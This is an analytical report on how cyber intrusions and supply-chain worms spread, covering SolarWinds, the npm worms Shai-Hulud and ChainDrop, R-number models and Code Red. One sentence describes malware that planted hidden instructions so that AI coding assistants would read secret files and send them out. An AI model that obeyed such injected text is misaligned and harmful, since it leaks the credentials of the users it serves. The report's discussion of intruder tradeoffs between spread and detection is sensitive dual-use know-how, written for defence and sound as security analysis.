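SolarWinds used a sample of internet address look-ups to estimate how many customers' servers had communicated with the attackers after the first check-in. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but the government's independent count is close to its estimate. Further communication also does not prove a deep compromise. Palo Alto Networks, for example, is on Netresec's list of targets but says it stopped the intruders on the Orion server. The attackers may therefore have moved deeper into even fewer customers' networks than SolarWinds estimated.

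But the whole campaign could have had more victims. CISA investigated intrusions by what seemed to be the same group at organisations that didn't use Orion, or that had it but showed no sign that anyone had exploited it. In some cases the intruders had guessed passwords or found poorly protected administrator credentials that worked from outside. CISA did not say how many of these victims there were. SolarWinds' figure excludes them by design, but the government's may include some, which could explain why it is slightly higher.

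### Why so few?

One explanation is that the attackers, who were probably spies, only wanted a few targets. The *Joint Statement* (2021) from CISA and other agencies called the campaign an intelligence-gathering effort. About 80% of the customers in Microsoft's count were in the United States, and CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Compromised 40-plus Microsoft Customers* put the share in the IT sector at 44%. Random selection from a list of Orion users would not produce such a concentration. The check-in also makes most sense as a way to pick out a few interesting organisations from many.

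The access the attackers gave up is even better evidence. They permanently shut down their code on some installations. In June 2020 they removed it from SolarWinds' build system, which ended the supply of new footholds six months before anyone discovered the attack. Microsoft suggests that they may have had enough interesting targets by then.

The dates when the attackers chose their targets fit this reading. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* (2021) uses public records of the check-ins to list 28 installations that the attackers had marked for further instructions. Eight first appear in May 2020, eleven in June and seven in July, but only one in August and one in September. The records are incomplete, so the monthly numbers are rough, but the attackers seem to have almost stopped choosing new targets while thousands of exposed organisations remained. Their criteria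 were fairly broad, since the list includes the government of Pima County as well as large technology companies.

Fear of discovery would also have kept the number down. Even a small risk of detection in each network adds up over many networks. If one victim traced an intrusion back to Orion, the attackers stood to lose their access to all the others, as they did in December. They clearly took this risk seriously. The backdoor waited for two weeks, the second tool was different on every machine, and FireEye found that many intrusions had their own control servers. Microsoft called the variation between machines an "incredible effort" that it did not normally see from other attackers. These precautions show that each additional target took extra work, but they don't prove that fear of discovery limited the number of intrusions, because attackers with no interest in the other 17,900 customers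 would still have wanted to stay hidden in the first 100.

The third explanation, a shortage of skilled operators, has the weakest evidence. The work was manual. According to Microsoft, the attackers placed their second-stage tools on victims' machines between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, which looks like a team's working day, though they may also have picked those hours to blend in. Only an enormous staff could have repeated a month of preparation and a separate set of tools for each machine across 18,000 organisations. But nobody outside knows how large the team was, and CISA described it as well-resourced. If a lack of people had been the main limit, we would expect the team to take on new targets as it finished with old ones. The drop in August is evidence against a shortage, unless the operators were still busy with the networks they had entered.

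The attackers' own aims probably explain most of the gap, and the risk of discovery gave them a good reason not to go beyond those aims. They reduced that risk by putting more work into each machine, which added to their shortage of labour. An attacker with much cheaper labour, including one that used AI agents, could have taken the same care in more networks. But it would still have had to send every customer the same backdoor, so one victim who discovered it could have exposed it everywhere.

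The gap between downloads and deeper intrusions is also less reassuring if it reflects the attackers' choice rather than the victims' defences. Criminals seeking ransoms might have found thousands of the ignored customers worth attacking. They would probably have lost the backdoor much sooner, though, because victims have to know about an attack before they will pay a ransom.

By the definition of compounding used here, the campaign had one very large gain and showed little sign of accelerating afterward. Control of one build system gave the attackers up to 18,000 possible footholds, and they then chose to stop adding more. They could still have started a second round. In CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised*, Neuberger said that many of the private victims were technology companies, especially vendors whose products could be used for further intrusions. Microsoft,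 one of the affected companies, disclosed that someone had used an internal account to view some of its source code, as TechTarget reported, but its statement of 17 December said it had found no indication that the intruders had used its systems to attack anyone else.

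## Can a supply-chain attack spread by itself from one supplier to the next?

Since September 2025, several worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next, have spread among open-source developers, who share their code and build on each other's. A developer often keeps the credential for releasing her software on the same computer where she installs other people's, so a worm in a package she installs can use that credential to release infected versions of her own software. The SolarWinds attackers would have had a much longer route. To start a second round from the software companies they had reached, they would have had to work their way to each company's build system by hand.

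### What one installation trusts

Much of a modern program consists of packages, pieces of ready-made code that each do one job, such as formatting a date. Developers get them from a registry, a public store of packages. The main registry for JavaScript, the language behind most websites, is npm. A package can depend on other packages, which have their own dependencies, and a single npm command downloads them all. Unless the developer has fixed exact versions, npm normally picks the newest compatible ones.

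*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped these dependencies for 676,539 packages, using data up to April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 others, maintained by about 40 people. Any of those packages could run a script during installation with all the rights of the person installing it. An average package had about 230 others depending on it directly or indirectly, and each of the top five had more than 134,000.

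An account with publishing rights to a package can release new versions under the package's existing name. The account that first publishes the package gets these rights and can share them with others, whom npm calls maintainers. The package's users don't control who gets these rights and usually don't notice when they are shared. By 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015.

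Zimmermann and colleagues also found that an attacker who chose the most useful account at each step could reach more than half of all npm packages through 20 maintainers. Each further account added little, presumably because its packages reached mostly the same users as the first 20. This concentration could also help defenders. By the researchers' measure, vetting about 140 maintainers would have halved the risk from stolen accounts.

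These numbers are more than eight years old, and newer ones cover individual packages rather than the whole registry. According to OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*, 1,703 packages depended on the storage package keyv in August 2026, and it had 154 million downloads a week. Its maintainer also controlled two other packages with almost as many downloads. One person can still have enormous reach, but it's unclear whether 20 people would still be enough to reach half of npm.

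### How a victim becomes a supplier

Many projects release new versions automatically, using a stored token that lets a program publish on the developer's behalf. If a developer installs a tainted package on a computer that holds such a token, the malicious code can use it to release tainted versions of her own packages. Her users then install those because they trust her.

Suppose a package carrying a worm gets onto 1,000 computers. On 990 of them, the worm finds passwords and keys worth stealing, but nothing that lets it publish packages. The other ten belong to developers with publishing tokens, and the worm can spread to new suppliers only through those ten. If it compromises more than ten new suppliers this way before someone stops it, the outbreak grows. The reproduction number (R), the average number of new suppliers the attacker compromises through each supplier before losing access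 to it, is then above one.

npm now offers a way to publish without a stored token. As Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains, a maintainer can name a repository, the online folder that holds a project's code, and an automated job in it that may release the package. GitHub, the company that hosts the repository and also owns npm, vouches for the job each time it runs, and npm gives it a credential that expires within minutes.

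This removes one thing to steal, but anyone who controls the repository can start the job. npm identified repositories only by name, so until a fix in 2026, an outsider could sometimes publish a package without breaking in, by claiming the old name of a repository that its maintainer had renamed or deleted. Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed this way and did not know whether anyone had used the flaw.

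### From one supplier to another by hand

People linked supply-chain attacks before worms did it automatically. In March 2023, 3CX, which makes telephone software for offices and claimed about 600,000 business customers, sent some of them a tainted version of its desktop program. Mandiant traced the intrusion to a 3CX employee who had installed X_TRADER, a futures-trading program, on a personal computer. Attackers had already tampered with X_TRADER, which let them steal the employee's company login. They used the login to enter 3CX's network and moved from there to the systems that built its software.

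3CX's customers reported antivirus warnings on 22 March, and the company confirmed the compromise about a week later. The security company Kaspersky found a second backdoor on fewer than ten machines, which suggests that the attackers chose their targets as carefully as those behind SolarWinds. The supply-chain attack had two stages, and people had to carry out each one.

Investigators traced the tj-actions attack of March 2025 back through two other open-source projects to a developer's token that attackers had stolen months earlier. The attackers eventually altered a small add-on that more than 23,000 repositories used in their automated jobs. These jobs test and release software, so they often hold credentials. The add-on then wrote those credentials into the jobs' logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

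GitHub took the add-on offline within about a day. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories that had leaked credentials, fewer than 1% of those exposed. Many of the exposed repositories had not run the job during that time, and some of the leaked credentials were temporary and soon expired.

### The worm of September 2025

In late August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a developer toolkit downloaded as many as six million times a week (Krebs on Security, 2025). The code searched users' computers for tokens. Three weeks later, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. Eriksen, in *S1ngularity/nx attackers strike again*, judged that it came from the same attackers, who had now automated the whole process. It is not established which credential they used first, though tokens from the Nx attack would have been a convenient start.

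When the worm found a publishing token, it altered the 20 most popular packages that the token could release and published a new version of each, according to a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security. Other security companies had counted 40 infected packages by the time the security firm Aikido received its alert. Another 147 followed, including some from CrowdStrike. The worm also posted stolen credentials publicly on GitHub. About a week after the outbreak, GitHub announced it had removed more than 500 packages.

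A second wave began on 21 November. BeyondMachines' *Massive NPM supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* says it was detected on 24 November and that counts of infected packages range from 492 to 1,000. Aikido counted 492, and CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* puts the monthly downloads of those packages at 132 million. These figures don't measure how many people installed an infected version or lost a credential.

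npm had announced that it would cancel its older publishing tokens on 9 December. In Eriksen, in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, the timing looks deliberate, since many maintainers had not yet switched to the safer method. If he is right, the announcement gave attackers with stolen tokens a reason to use them at once. Such deadlines may bring attacks forward even when they prevent later ones.

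### Replacing some credentials but not all

In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that searches code for known weaknesses. Developers run Trivy in automated jobs, so the tampered version could read the credentials in those jobs. Aqua Security had replaced its own credentials after an intrusion a few weeks earlier, but not all at once. It acknowledged that the attackers might have obtained new ones while some old ones still worked.

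Aqua withdrew the tainted releases within a day. By then, a worm called CanisterWorm had begun using stolen publishing tokens to spread through dozens of npm packages. The tokens seem to have come from the Trivy attack. It is unclear how many of Trivy's users lost credentials. If an intruder read the new credentials as they came in, replacing the old ones achieved little. A company can prevent this by locking the intruder out of its credential store before creating new credentials.

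On 19 May, attackers published 639 compromised versions of 323 npm packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. OpenAI was among the companies that confirmed exposure in the wider campaign. The same day, npm cancelled every token that could publish without a second login check, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Some legitimate projects could not publish releases until their maintainers set up new credentials.

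The campaign also became easier for others to repeat. IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again* reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, published its source code that month. GitHub quickly took it down, but copies probably survived. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware that also tried to steal credentials through AI coding assistants, using hidden instructions to read secret files and send them out.

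### ChainDrop

The ChainDrop worm of 4 August 2026 started when an attacker got into the GitHub account of Jared Wray, the maintainer of keyv. Nobody has confirmed how, according to the security company Cycode. At 09:02 UTC the attacker added malicious code to the project. Six minutes later, a comment from the same account warned against releasing anything until someone had investigated, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026). The malicious version still came out at 09:35.

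The attacker did not need an npm token for this step because the project's own release job published the package. The job used npm's newer publishing method, which was supposed to make stolen tokens useless. The release also included a valid record of the repository and job that produced it. Like the signature on SolarWinds' updates, the record was genuine but did not show whether the code was safe.

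Within an hour, the attacker had released ten more of Wray's packages. According to Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, the first package that the worm itself infected appeared at 09:38, three minutes after the tainted keyv. By 13:20 the worm had used the credentials of more than a dozen organisations to publish altered versions of 433 more packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, names Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among the companies whose packages were infected.

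In four hours, the worm spread from one supplier to somewhat more than a dozen. The number of affected packages grew about fortyfold, from 11 to 444, which makes the spread between suppliers look faster than it was. When the worm finds a token that a company uses to publish many packages, all of those packages are added to the count. ServiceTitan, a software company, accounts for 141 of the 433 added packages, and three groups of packages make up 293 of them.

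The published timelines also don't show which victim infected which. All those organisations may have installed one of Wray's packages directly, in which case the worm spread by only one step, and that step produced the burst of new packages. If some of them caught it from each other, the worm had begun to spread from supplier to supplier by itself, as its makers intended.

Datadog Security Labs found that the worm could publish only with npm tokens that were exempt from the second login check. npm had cancelled all such tokens eleven weeks earlier, so the ones the worm used were presumably new, created by maintainers whose automated releases had stopped working. Cancelling tokens makes those already stolen useless, but it has to be repeated as long as people can create new ones of the same kind.

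npm began removing packages at 10:39, just over an hour after the tainted keyv appeared. By 18:10 it had replaced all 11 original packages with safe versions, while two of the packages infected by the worm still offered tainted ones.

Investigators disagree more about the counts than about the times. IT Pro gives Aikido's figure as 444 packages and 1,381 versions, while Likhith counts 2,212 versions of the same number of packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes Aikido as finding 868 packages. The differences probably arise partly because the worm republishes dozens of old versions of one package, and partly because investigators counted at different times.

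Confirmed harm is much smaller. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, detected the worm running in ten separate environments. The team also found 453 public repositories, in five accounts, that matched the worm's way of storing stolen data. Both figures are minimums, because one security company sees only part of the internet and the worm used public repositories mainly as a fallback when it could not reach the attackers' own server.

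### Why two billion downloads are not two billion victims

News reports on ChainDrop often mentioned that the infected packages had two billion downloads a month. That figure counts the usual monthly downloads of all versions of those packages, by both people and machines, so it measures how popular the packages are and can't be used to tell who received a tainted version.

The same user appears in the total many times. NewMaxx (2026), in *Catch-Up Bulletin, June 23 to August 28, 2026*, notes the "heavy overlap" between the packages. Installing ESLint, a common program for checking code, downloads two of Wray's packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, and so adds at least two to the total. An automated job may download everything again each time it runs, so one busy company can account for thousands of downloads a day.

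The number falls further because the tainted version of keyv was npm's default for about 100 minutes, until around 11:15. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 1.5 million of the usual 154 million would have fallen in that window. Most of those would probably have been safe, because the tainted release was version 6.0.0, and a project that asks for version 5 or anything compatible with it normally doesn't get version 6. But the tainted flat-cache was a minor update, so a project that accepts compatible versions could have received it automatically.

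Nearly all of the two billion monthly downloads also came from packages compromised at the start of the attack. By Likhith's figures, the 11 packages released from Wray's projects had about 515 million downloads a week, or about 2.2 billion a month. The other 433 packages that the worm spread to added very little reach, at least as measured by downloads. They could still be valuable to the attackers, because some belonged to companies whose build systems hold credentials for customers' data.

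An attack on popular packages can do little harm, as one in September 2025 showed. The attackers tricked developers with fake messages from npm and altered at least two dozen packages. A researcher told Krebs on Security that they had "compromised billions of websites and apps", but the code only tried to divert cryptocurrency payments, and defenders dealt with it within hours.

### Later in 2026

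The worms kept appearing after August, but the ones on npm stayed small. Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reported in September that a known version of Shai-Hulud had turned up in four releases after a 111-day pause. On 8 October, attackers compromised a package from Tensorlake, which provides computers for running AI agents. Researchers noticed after about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package normally gets about 12,000 downloads a week, which averages to about 13 in 11 minutes.

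Not every worm was detected so quickly. Later in October, researchers at JFrog found a worm in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners, with some of the activity dating back to July, as IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports. A worm that infects a few projects attracts less attention than one that releases hundreds of packages in a morning, so fast outbreaks may be a poor guide to how long a quiet one can last.

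Other attackers collected credentials without using them to infect more packages. The GhostAction campaign, which first appeared in 2025, returned in October and used two compromised accounts to add a credential-stealing job to tens of thousands of repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* notes that researchers had seen no tainted packages result from it when they published their findings.

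The largest wave by number of accounts began on 10 November. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts. The attacker tested these accounts' access to 61,764 repositories, and one in six tests was on a repository that the account did not own but could change as a collaborator. Malicious code ran and sent out credentials in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3% of those tested. Automated release jobs then added the code to two published packages, but in one of them it could not run on users' machines. The thousands of compromised accounts therefore led to hardly any infected suppliers, although Aikido thought that the attacker mainly wanted credentials.

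### After the packages are gone

npm can remove a tainted package for everyone at once, which ends its spread to new users. It can't remove the copies already running on their computers or cancel the cloud credentials they have lost. Late on 4 August, when npm had removed most of the ChainDrop packages, the attackers switched to a new server. Within about 19 hours, Unit 42 saw traffic to it from victims' networks on four continents.

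Victims therefore have to replace every credential that the malicious code could have read. It's safer to clean the computer before cancelling its tokens, but this gives the attackers longer to use them. Likhith warns that ChainDrop installs a program that runs the attackers' code when someone cancels the stolen GitHub token. Unit 42 found the same program in its sample but no instruction that would start it, so cancelling the token may not have been dangerous in August. Mishcon de Reya describes a similar trap in the Tensorlake malware, which could delete the user's personal files.

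Old infections may also have helped new attackers. Accounts that GhostAction had hit in October were significantly more likely to be among the victims in November. In more than 100 repositories, the owners had not removed GhostAction's files a month later, and the new code was inside those files. Aikido believes that different people ran the two campaigns. The second group may have used credentials that the first had stolen, or both may have found the same poorly protected accounts.

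Replacing every stolen credential would not have been enough to keep the attackers out after the November attack, because the malicious code could also create new ways in. It could change a victim's settings at Amazon so that outside accounts could take on one of the victim's roles, and it could add new ways to log in at Microsoft. Victims have to find and remove each of these separately, as they did with the extra ways in that the SolarWinds intruders left.

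## When does spread grow by itself, and when does it die out?

Intruders also lose access, for example when a clerk changes her password, a technician reinstalls a laptop, or a registry removes a tainted package. The reproduction number, R, accounts for both gains and losses. For the npm worms it counted new suppliers, but it can also be the average number of new systems an intruder takes from each compromised system before losing access to it.

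Even when access compounds, meaning that each new account raises the expected gains, the total can still shrink. An intruder with ten stolen accounts may expect twice as many new ones next week as an intruder with five, but if victims cancel the accounts faster than that, both intruders will end up with none. The total grows by itself only if R is above one.

### When R is below one

Suppose that each system leads to 0.8 new ones on average. One foothold then yields 0.8 further systems, which yield 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, including the foothold, is

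1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which comes to 5 when R is 0.8. The intruder holds these five systems at one time or another, not necessarily all together.

Small changes in R make a large difference when R is close to one. An intrusion compromises an average of 2 systems in total when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the average by only a third of a system.

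Individual intrusions vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of new systems an attacker reaches from each compromised system follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual when many independent attempts each have a small chance of success. If R is 0.8, about 45% of footholds spread to no other system, but about 4% grow to two dozen systems or more in total. So one large intrusion doesn't prove that R is above one.

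### When R is above one

If R is 1.5, the expected number of newly compromised systems grows by half each round and reaches about 58 in the tenth, but many outbreaks die out before then. If the number of systems compromised from each foothold follows a Poisson distribution, the first foothold has a 22% chance of leading to no others, and later rounds can fail in the same way.

Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one foothold eventually dies out. This happens only if every line of spread from the foothold dies out too, which gives

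q = e^(R(q − 1))

The equation always has the solution q = 1, and when R is above one it also has a smaller solution. Sagitov and Minuesa (2016) state the general rule in *Defective Galton-Watson processes* that the probability of dying out is the smallest non-negative solution. For R = 1.5 this is 0.417, so about 42% of outbreaks die out by chance even though the average outbreak grows.

An intrusion has a substantial chance of dying out by luck only at the start, while it has few footholds. If the spread from each of five independent footholds has a 0.417 chance of dying out, the chance that all five die out is 0.417⁵, or 1.3%. A supply-chain compromise that begins with hundreds of footholds will practically never die out by chance.

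### Running out of machines

No outbreak can keep growing at the same rate, because the network has a limited number of machines. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe this with a single equation for worms that try internet addresses at random. Write a for the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K for the number of others that each copy infects per hour at the start. Then

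da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The equation includes the factor a because more copies make more attempts. The factor (1 − a) is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. When a is 1%, nearly every vulnerable machine that a copy finds is new, but when a is 90%, nine out of ten are already infected. Infections therefore follow an S-shaped curve, and the worm takes as long to get from 50% to 99% as from 1% to 50%.

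This equation assumes that nobody cleans infected machines, so the worm ends up infecting all of them. If defenders clean and secure infected machines as the worm spreads, the outbreak stops earlier. Suppose R starts at 1.5 and every machine can reach every other. Once a third of the machines are infected or secured, each copy leads on average to only one new infection (1.5 × ⅔), and after that the outbreak shrinks. The machines still infected keep infecting others for a while, so the worm eventually reaches about 58% of the network.

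### Code Red and Slammer

The first version of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, spread slowly because every copy worked through the same lists of addresses. New copies mostly tried machines that earlier ones had already tried, so they added almost nothing to the spread. On 19 July a nearly identical version appeared in which each copy drew its own random addresses. According to Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, this version infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours.

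Staniford and colleagues fitted their curve to the attempts that one site received and got a K of 1.8 per hour. If the new version started on one of about 360,000 vulnerable machines, the equation predicts that it would reach half of them after about 7.1 hours. This agrees well with the gap of about seven hours between around 10:00 UTC, when Moore and colleagues noticed the change, and just before 17:00, when the fitted curve passes the halfway point. The equation also predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues measured just over 2,000, but part of their monitoring failed at about that time. Growth had already slowed when the worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed.

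The exact rate is less certain. A K of 1.8 means that the number of infections doubled every 23 minutes at first, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. All three researchers who had fitted the curve also co-wrote that paper.

When Code Red became active again on 1 August, the fitted K was only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines since July. But Moore, Shannon and claffy tested random samples of the machines infected in July and found that owners had patched only 32% before the second outbreak. The worm also reached about 275,000 addresses on its first day back, 77% of the July total. The curve described the outbreak's shape well but was a poor guide to how many machines were still vulnerable.

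Counting the victims was also difficult. In the first half of August, the researchers saw the worm coming from two million addresses, but from at most 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so the same machine could be counted many times. Other machines shared an address, so each group was counted as one.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. It infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90% of the vulnerable ones, within ten minutes. Its growth followed the expected curve closely at first, then levelled off abruptly because the copies were filling up the network connections they shared, so each new copy mostly took capacity from the others. After three minutes the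 copies were making more than 55 million infection attempts a second, enough to try every possible internet address about once every 78 seconds.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Although it spread much faster than Code Red, it probably infected fewer machines because fewer were vulnerable to it.

At its growth rate of 1.8 infections an hour, a copy of Code Red took about 33 minutes to infect one more machine. To keep R below one, defenders would have had to stop the average copy sooner than that, and within about 12 seconds for Slammer.

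Defenders have more time to react if they can block every copy of a worm at once instead of blocking infected machines one by one. CAIDA, an internet-measurement centre, calculated how fast defenders must react to a worm that makes ten infection attempts a second, about as many as Code Red. To hold it to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, they would have to block each infected machine within 25 minutes. If they filtered out the worm's content instead, they could take up to three hours.

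### A worked example with suppliers

Whether a worm that guesses addresses dies out depends on how many addresses each infected machine tries, not how fast it tries them. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, show that R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, is the number of addresses it tries multiplied by the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable machine. For Code Red that chance was about 1 in 11,930. If a network limits each machine to 11,930 new addresses, an infected machine therefore infects at most one other on average, however quickly it tries them. For Slammer the limit would be 35,791, assuming 120,000 vulnerable machines. The researchers calculate that a limit of 10,000 would have held Code Red to fewer than 360 machines with 99% probability, and that ordinary users would hardly notice the limit.

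For a worm that spreads through software packages, the multiplication has three factors. With invented numbers, suppose that people install a tainted package 200 times before the registry removes it. Developers who can publish packages of their own account for 2% of those installations, and the worm can use half of their credentials. Each compromised supplier then leads to

200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2

new suppliers. R is 2, and the outbreak doubles in every round. If the registry removes the package after 60 installations, R falls to 0.6 and the average outbreak ends with 2.5 suppliers, including the first. The break-even point is 100 installations. The registry could also leave the package up for all 200 and still hold R below one if the worm could use less than a quarter of the credentials.

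The more often people install a package, the sooner the registry has to remove it to keep R below 1. The registry has less than an hour if people install the package 100 times an hour, and less than six minutes if they install it 1,000 times an hour. At the higher rate, removing the package after 36 minutes would leave R at 6. An average over all packages is therefore a poor guide to the most popular ones. ChainDrop started with a very popular maintainer, so R may have been far lower for the organisations it reached next.

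### Why a few well-connected machines matter

Two outbreaks with the same R can have very different chances of dying out. If nine out of ten systems lead to no others and the tenth leads to 15, R is again 1.5, but the chance that an outbreak dies out is 94% instead of 42%. Most intruders in such a network would never get past their first system, but the few who reached a well-connected one could move on to 15 others.

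In a network where connections run both ways, well-connected machines are also easier to reach. If 1,000 machines have four connections each, an infection that travels along any connection arrives at a machine with four. If 990 of the machines instead have three connections and ten hubs have 103, the average per machine is still four, but the hubs, which are 1% of the machines, have 26% of all connection ends. An infection that travels along a random connection then arrives at a machine with an average of about 29 connections.

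Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, worked out what this does to the threshold. In their model, defenders clean infected machines, which can then catch the infection again. Write λ for the rate at which an infection crosses one connection, divided by the rate at which defenders clean a machine. The infection persists if

λ > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of connections and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. For the network with four connections each, the threshold is 0.25. With the ten hubs it is 0.035, so an infection about seven times weaker can survive.

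Scale-free networks have some machines with far more connections than average, and the largest hubs get larger as the network grows. The average squared number of connections then rises without limit, and the threshold falls towards zero. But an infection can survive without taking over the network. In the researchers' model network, where machines had six connections on average, an infection with λ at 0.05 would persist on only about 0.25% of them.

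They proposed this to explain something odd in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Few of the viruses caused a significant outbreak, but those that survived typically lasted between six and 14 months, even though antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks. An ordinary threshold would explain such persistence at low levels only if all these viruses happened to spread at a rate just above it.

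The threshold disappears only in an infinite network. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* cites May and Lloyd's point that any finite network has a threshold above zero. The connections in the model also run both ways, while a login often works in only one direction. An intruder can easily reach an office server that thousands of machines can log in to, but the server helps the intruder spread only if it also holds credentials for other machines.

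Defenders can also concentrate their efforts on hubs. If they secured the ten hubs in the invented network, a random connection would lead an infection to about 2.5 further connections on average, instead of 29. Securing ten machines at random would hardly change the number. In a later review, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argue that networks with hubs need different protection strategies for this reason.

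### When one discovery ends the campaign

All these models assume local eviction, meaning that an intruder who loses one system keeps the others. This assumption fits a worm like Code Red, whose copies worked independently, but not the SolarWinds attack, where the attackers were exposed everywhere once one victim discovered the intrusion.

Sagitov and Minuesa study a growing population in which each member has a small chance in every generation of stopping the whole process. Such a process always ends, however large R is. If the chance is 0.1% per member, a population of 1,000 has a 63% chance of being stopped in each generation.

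Powell's detection model also ends the whole attack at the first discovery, but it attaches the risk to each new access. Write d for that risk, which he set at 10%. The expected number of accesses before the one that gives the intruder away is

(1 − d) / d

An intruder who doubles the number of systems they control each round goes from 1 system to 1,024 in ten rounds, which takes 1,023 new accesses. If each new access independently has probability d of being detected, the chance of remaining undetected throughout is (1 − d)¹⁰²³.

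| Chance of discovery per access | Expected accesses before discovery | Chance of ten doublings unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | practically none |
| 1% | 99 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 90% |

At 0.1%, the tenth round carries a 40% chance of discovery, as much as the first nine rounds combined. An intruder who added one system per round would have a 99% chance of going undiscovered for ten rounds, but would then hold only 11 systems. An intruder who grows faster is likely to be discovered sooner, but on these assumptions can expect to take the same number of systems in total.

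Spreading faster gains an intruder more machines before discovery if the risk comes from holding systems rather than from entering them. *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (Trapman and Bootsma, 2008) analyses epidemics in which every infected individual has a constant chance of detection per day. If each machine an intruder holds leads to one new machine a week and has a 1% chance a week of giving the intruder away, the intruder can expect to gain about 100 new machines before discovery. With two new machines a week from each, the expected number is about 200. Real intruders probably face both risks, since a login may trigger an alarm and a scan may later find a backdoor left on a disk.

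Trapman and Bootsma show that the number of machines an intruder holds at discovery follows a geometric distribution, which has only one parameter. A researcher who sees only these counts, even from many outbreaks, therefore can't separate the speed of spread from the risk of detection. An intruder found with 100 machines may have spread quickly and carelessly or slowly and quietly.

Many real discoveries fall between the two kinds of eviction. Trapman and Bootsma give the example of Dutch and Nordic hospitals that find a patient with the resistant bacterium MRSA and then screen at least everyone on the same ward. Similarly, an incident team that finds one stolen account can check every machine the account has logged in to. The intruder then loses a cluster of systems but may keep others that have no visible link to that cluster.

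### What the equations leave out

Human intruders choose their targets, unlike a worm that guesses addresses. A low R may therefore reflect an intruder's restraint, as with the SolarWinds attackers, rather than strong defences. Intruders also tend to take the most useful systems first, so an R measured early in an intrusion may overstate later growth.

The equations also treat R and d as constant, though both can change as attackers and defenders learn. After Code Red returned in August 2001, the share of patched machines in the researchers' samples rose from 32% to 64%, although weeks of earlier warnings had raised it much less. The attackers had learned too, and the fast version of the worm appeared only a week after the slow first one. On 19 July, restarting a computer removed the worm, but many computers caught it again while their owners were installing the patch, so cleaning machines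 was not enough to lower R.

The least realistic assumption may be that each access carries an independent risk of discovery. Organisations use the same security products, so a tool that misses an intruder on one machine will probably miss the same intruder on the next. Suppose that the defenders' tools cannot detect the intruder in half of all campaigns, and that each access carries a 0.2% risk of discovery in the other half. The average risk per access is still 0.1%, but the chance of getting through ten doublings undetected rises from 36% to 56%. Shared tools can also start detecting the intruder on many machines at once, as they did when FireEye published its signatures for the Orion backdoor.

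## What slows or expels an intruder who is already inside?

An intruder's R depends on how much access each stolen credential gives and how long the intruder can keep using it. Defenders can restrict access before anyone breaks in. After a break-in, they have to notice the intruder, contain the spread and force the intruder out, and each of these steps can fail.

### Limiting what a stolen credential opens

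Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* matched 157 techniques for stealing credentials or gaining privileges with the defences that MITRE recommends in its catalogue. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of the techniques, and installing software updates against only about 10%. These figures give rare and common techniques equal weight, so tighter permissions would not necessarily stop 65% of attacks. But credentials matter more after the break-in than during it. Attackers first got in with a misused credential in 13% of Verizon's breaches, but credential misuse occurred at some stage in 39%, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

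A company can keep administrator tiers separate by giving each administrator a second account for the most sensitive systems, to be used only from a specially protected workstation. This fails when administrators use the second account from other machines, as almost all of them did on Powell's network.

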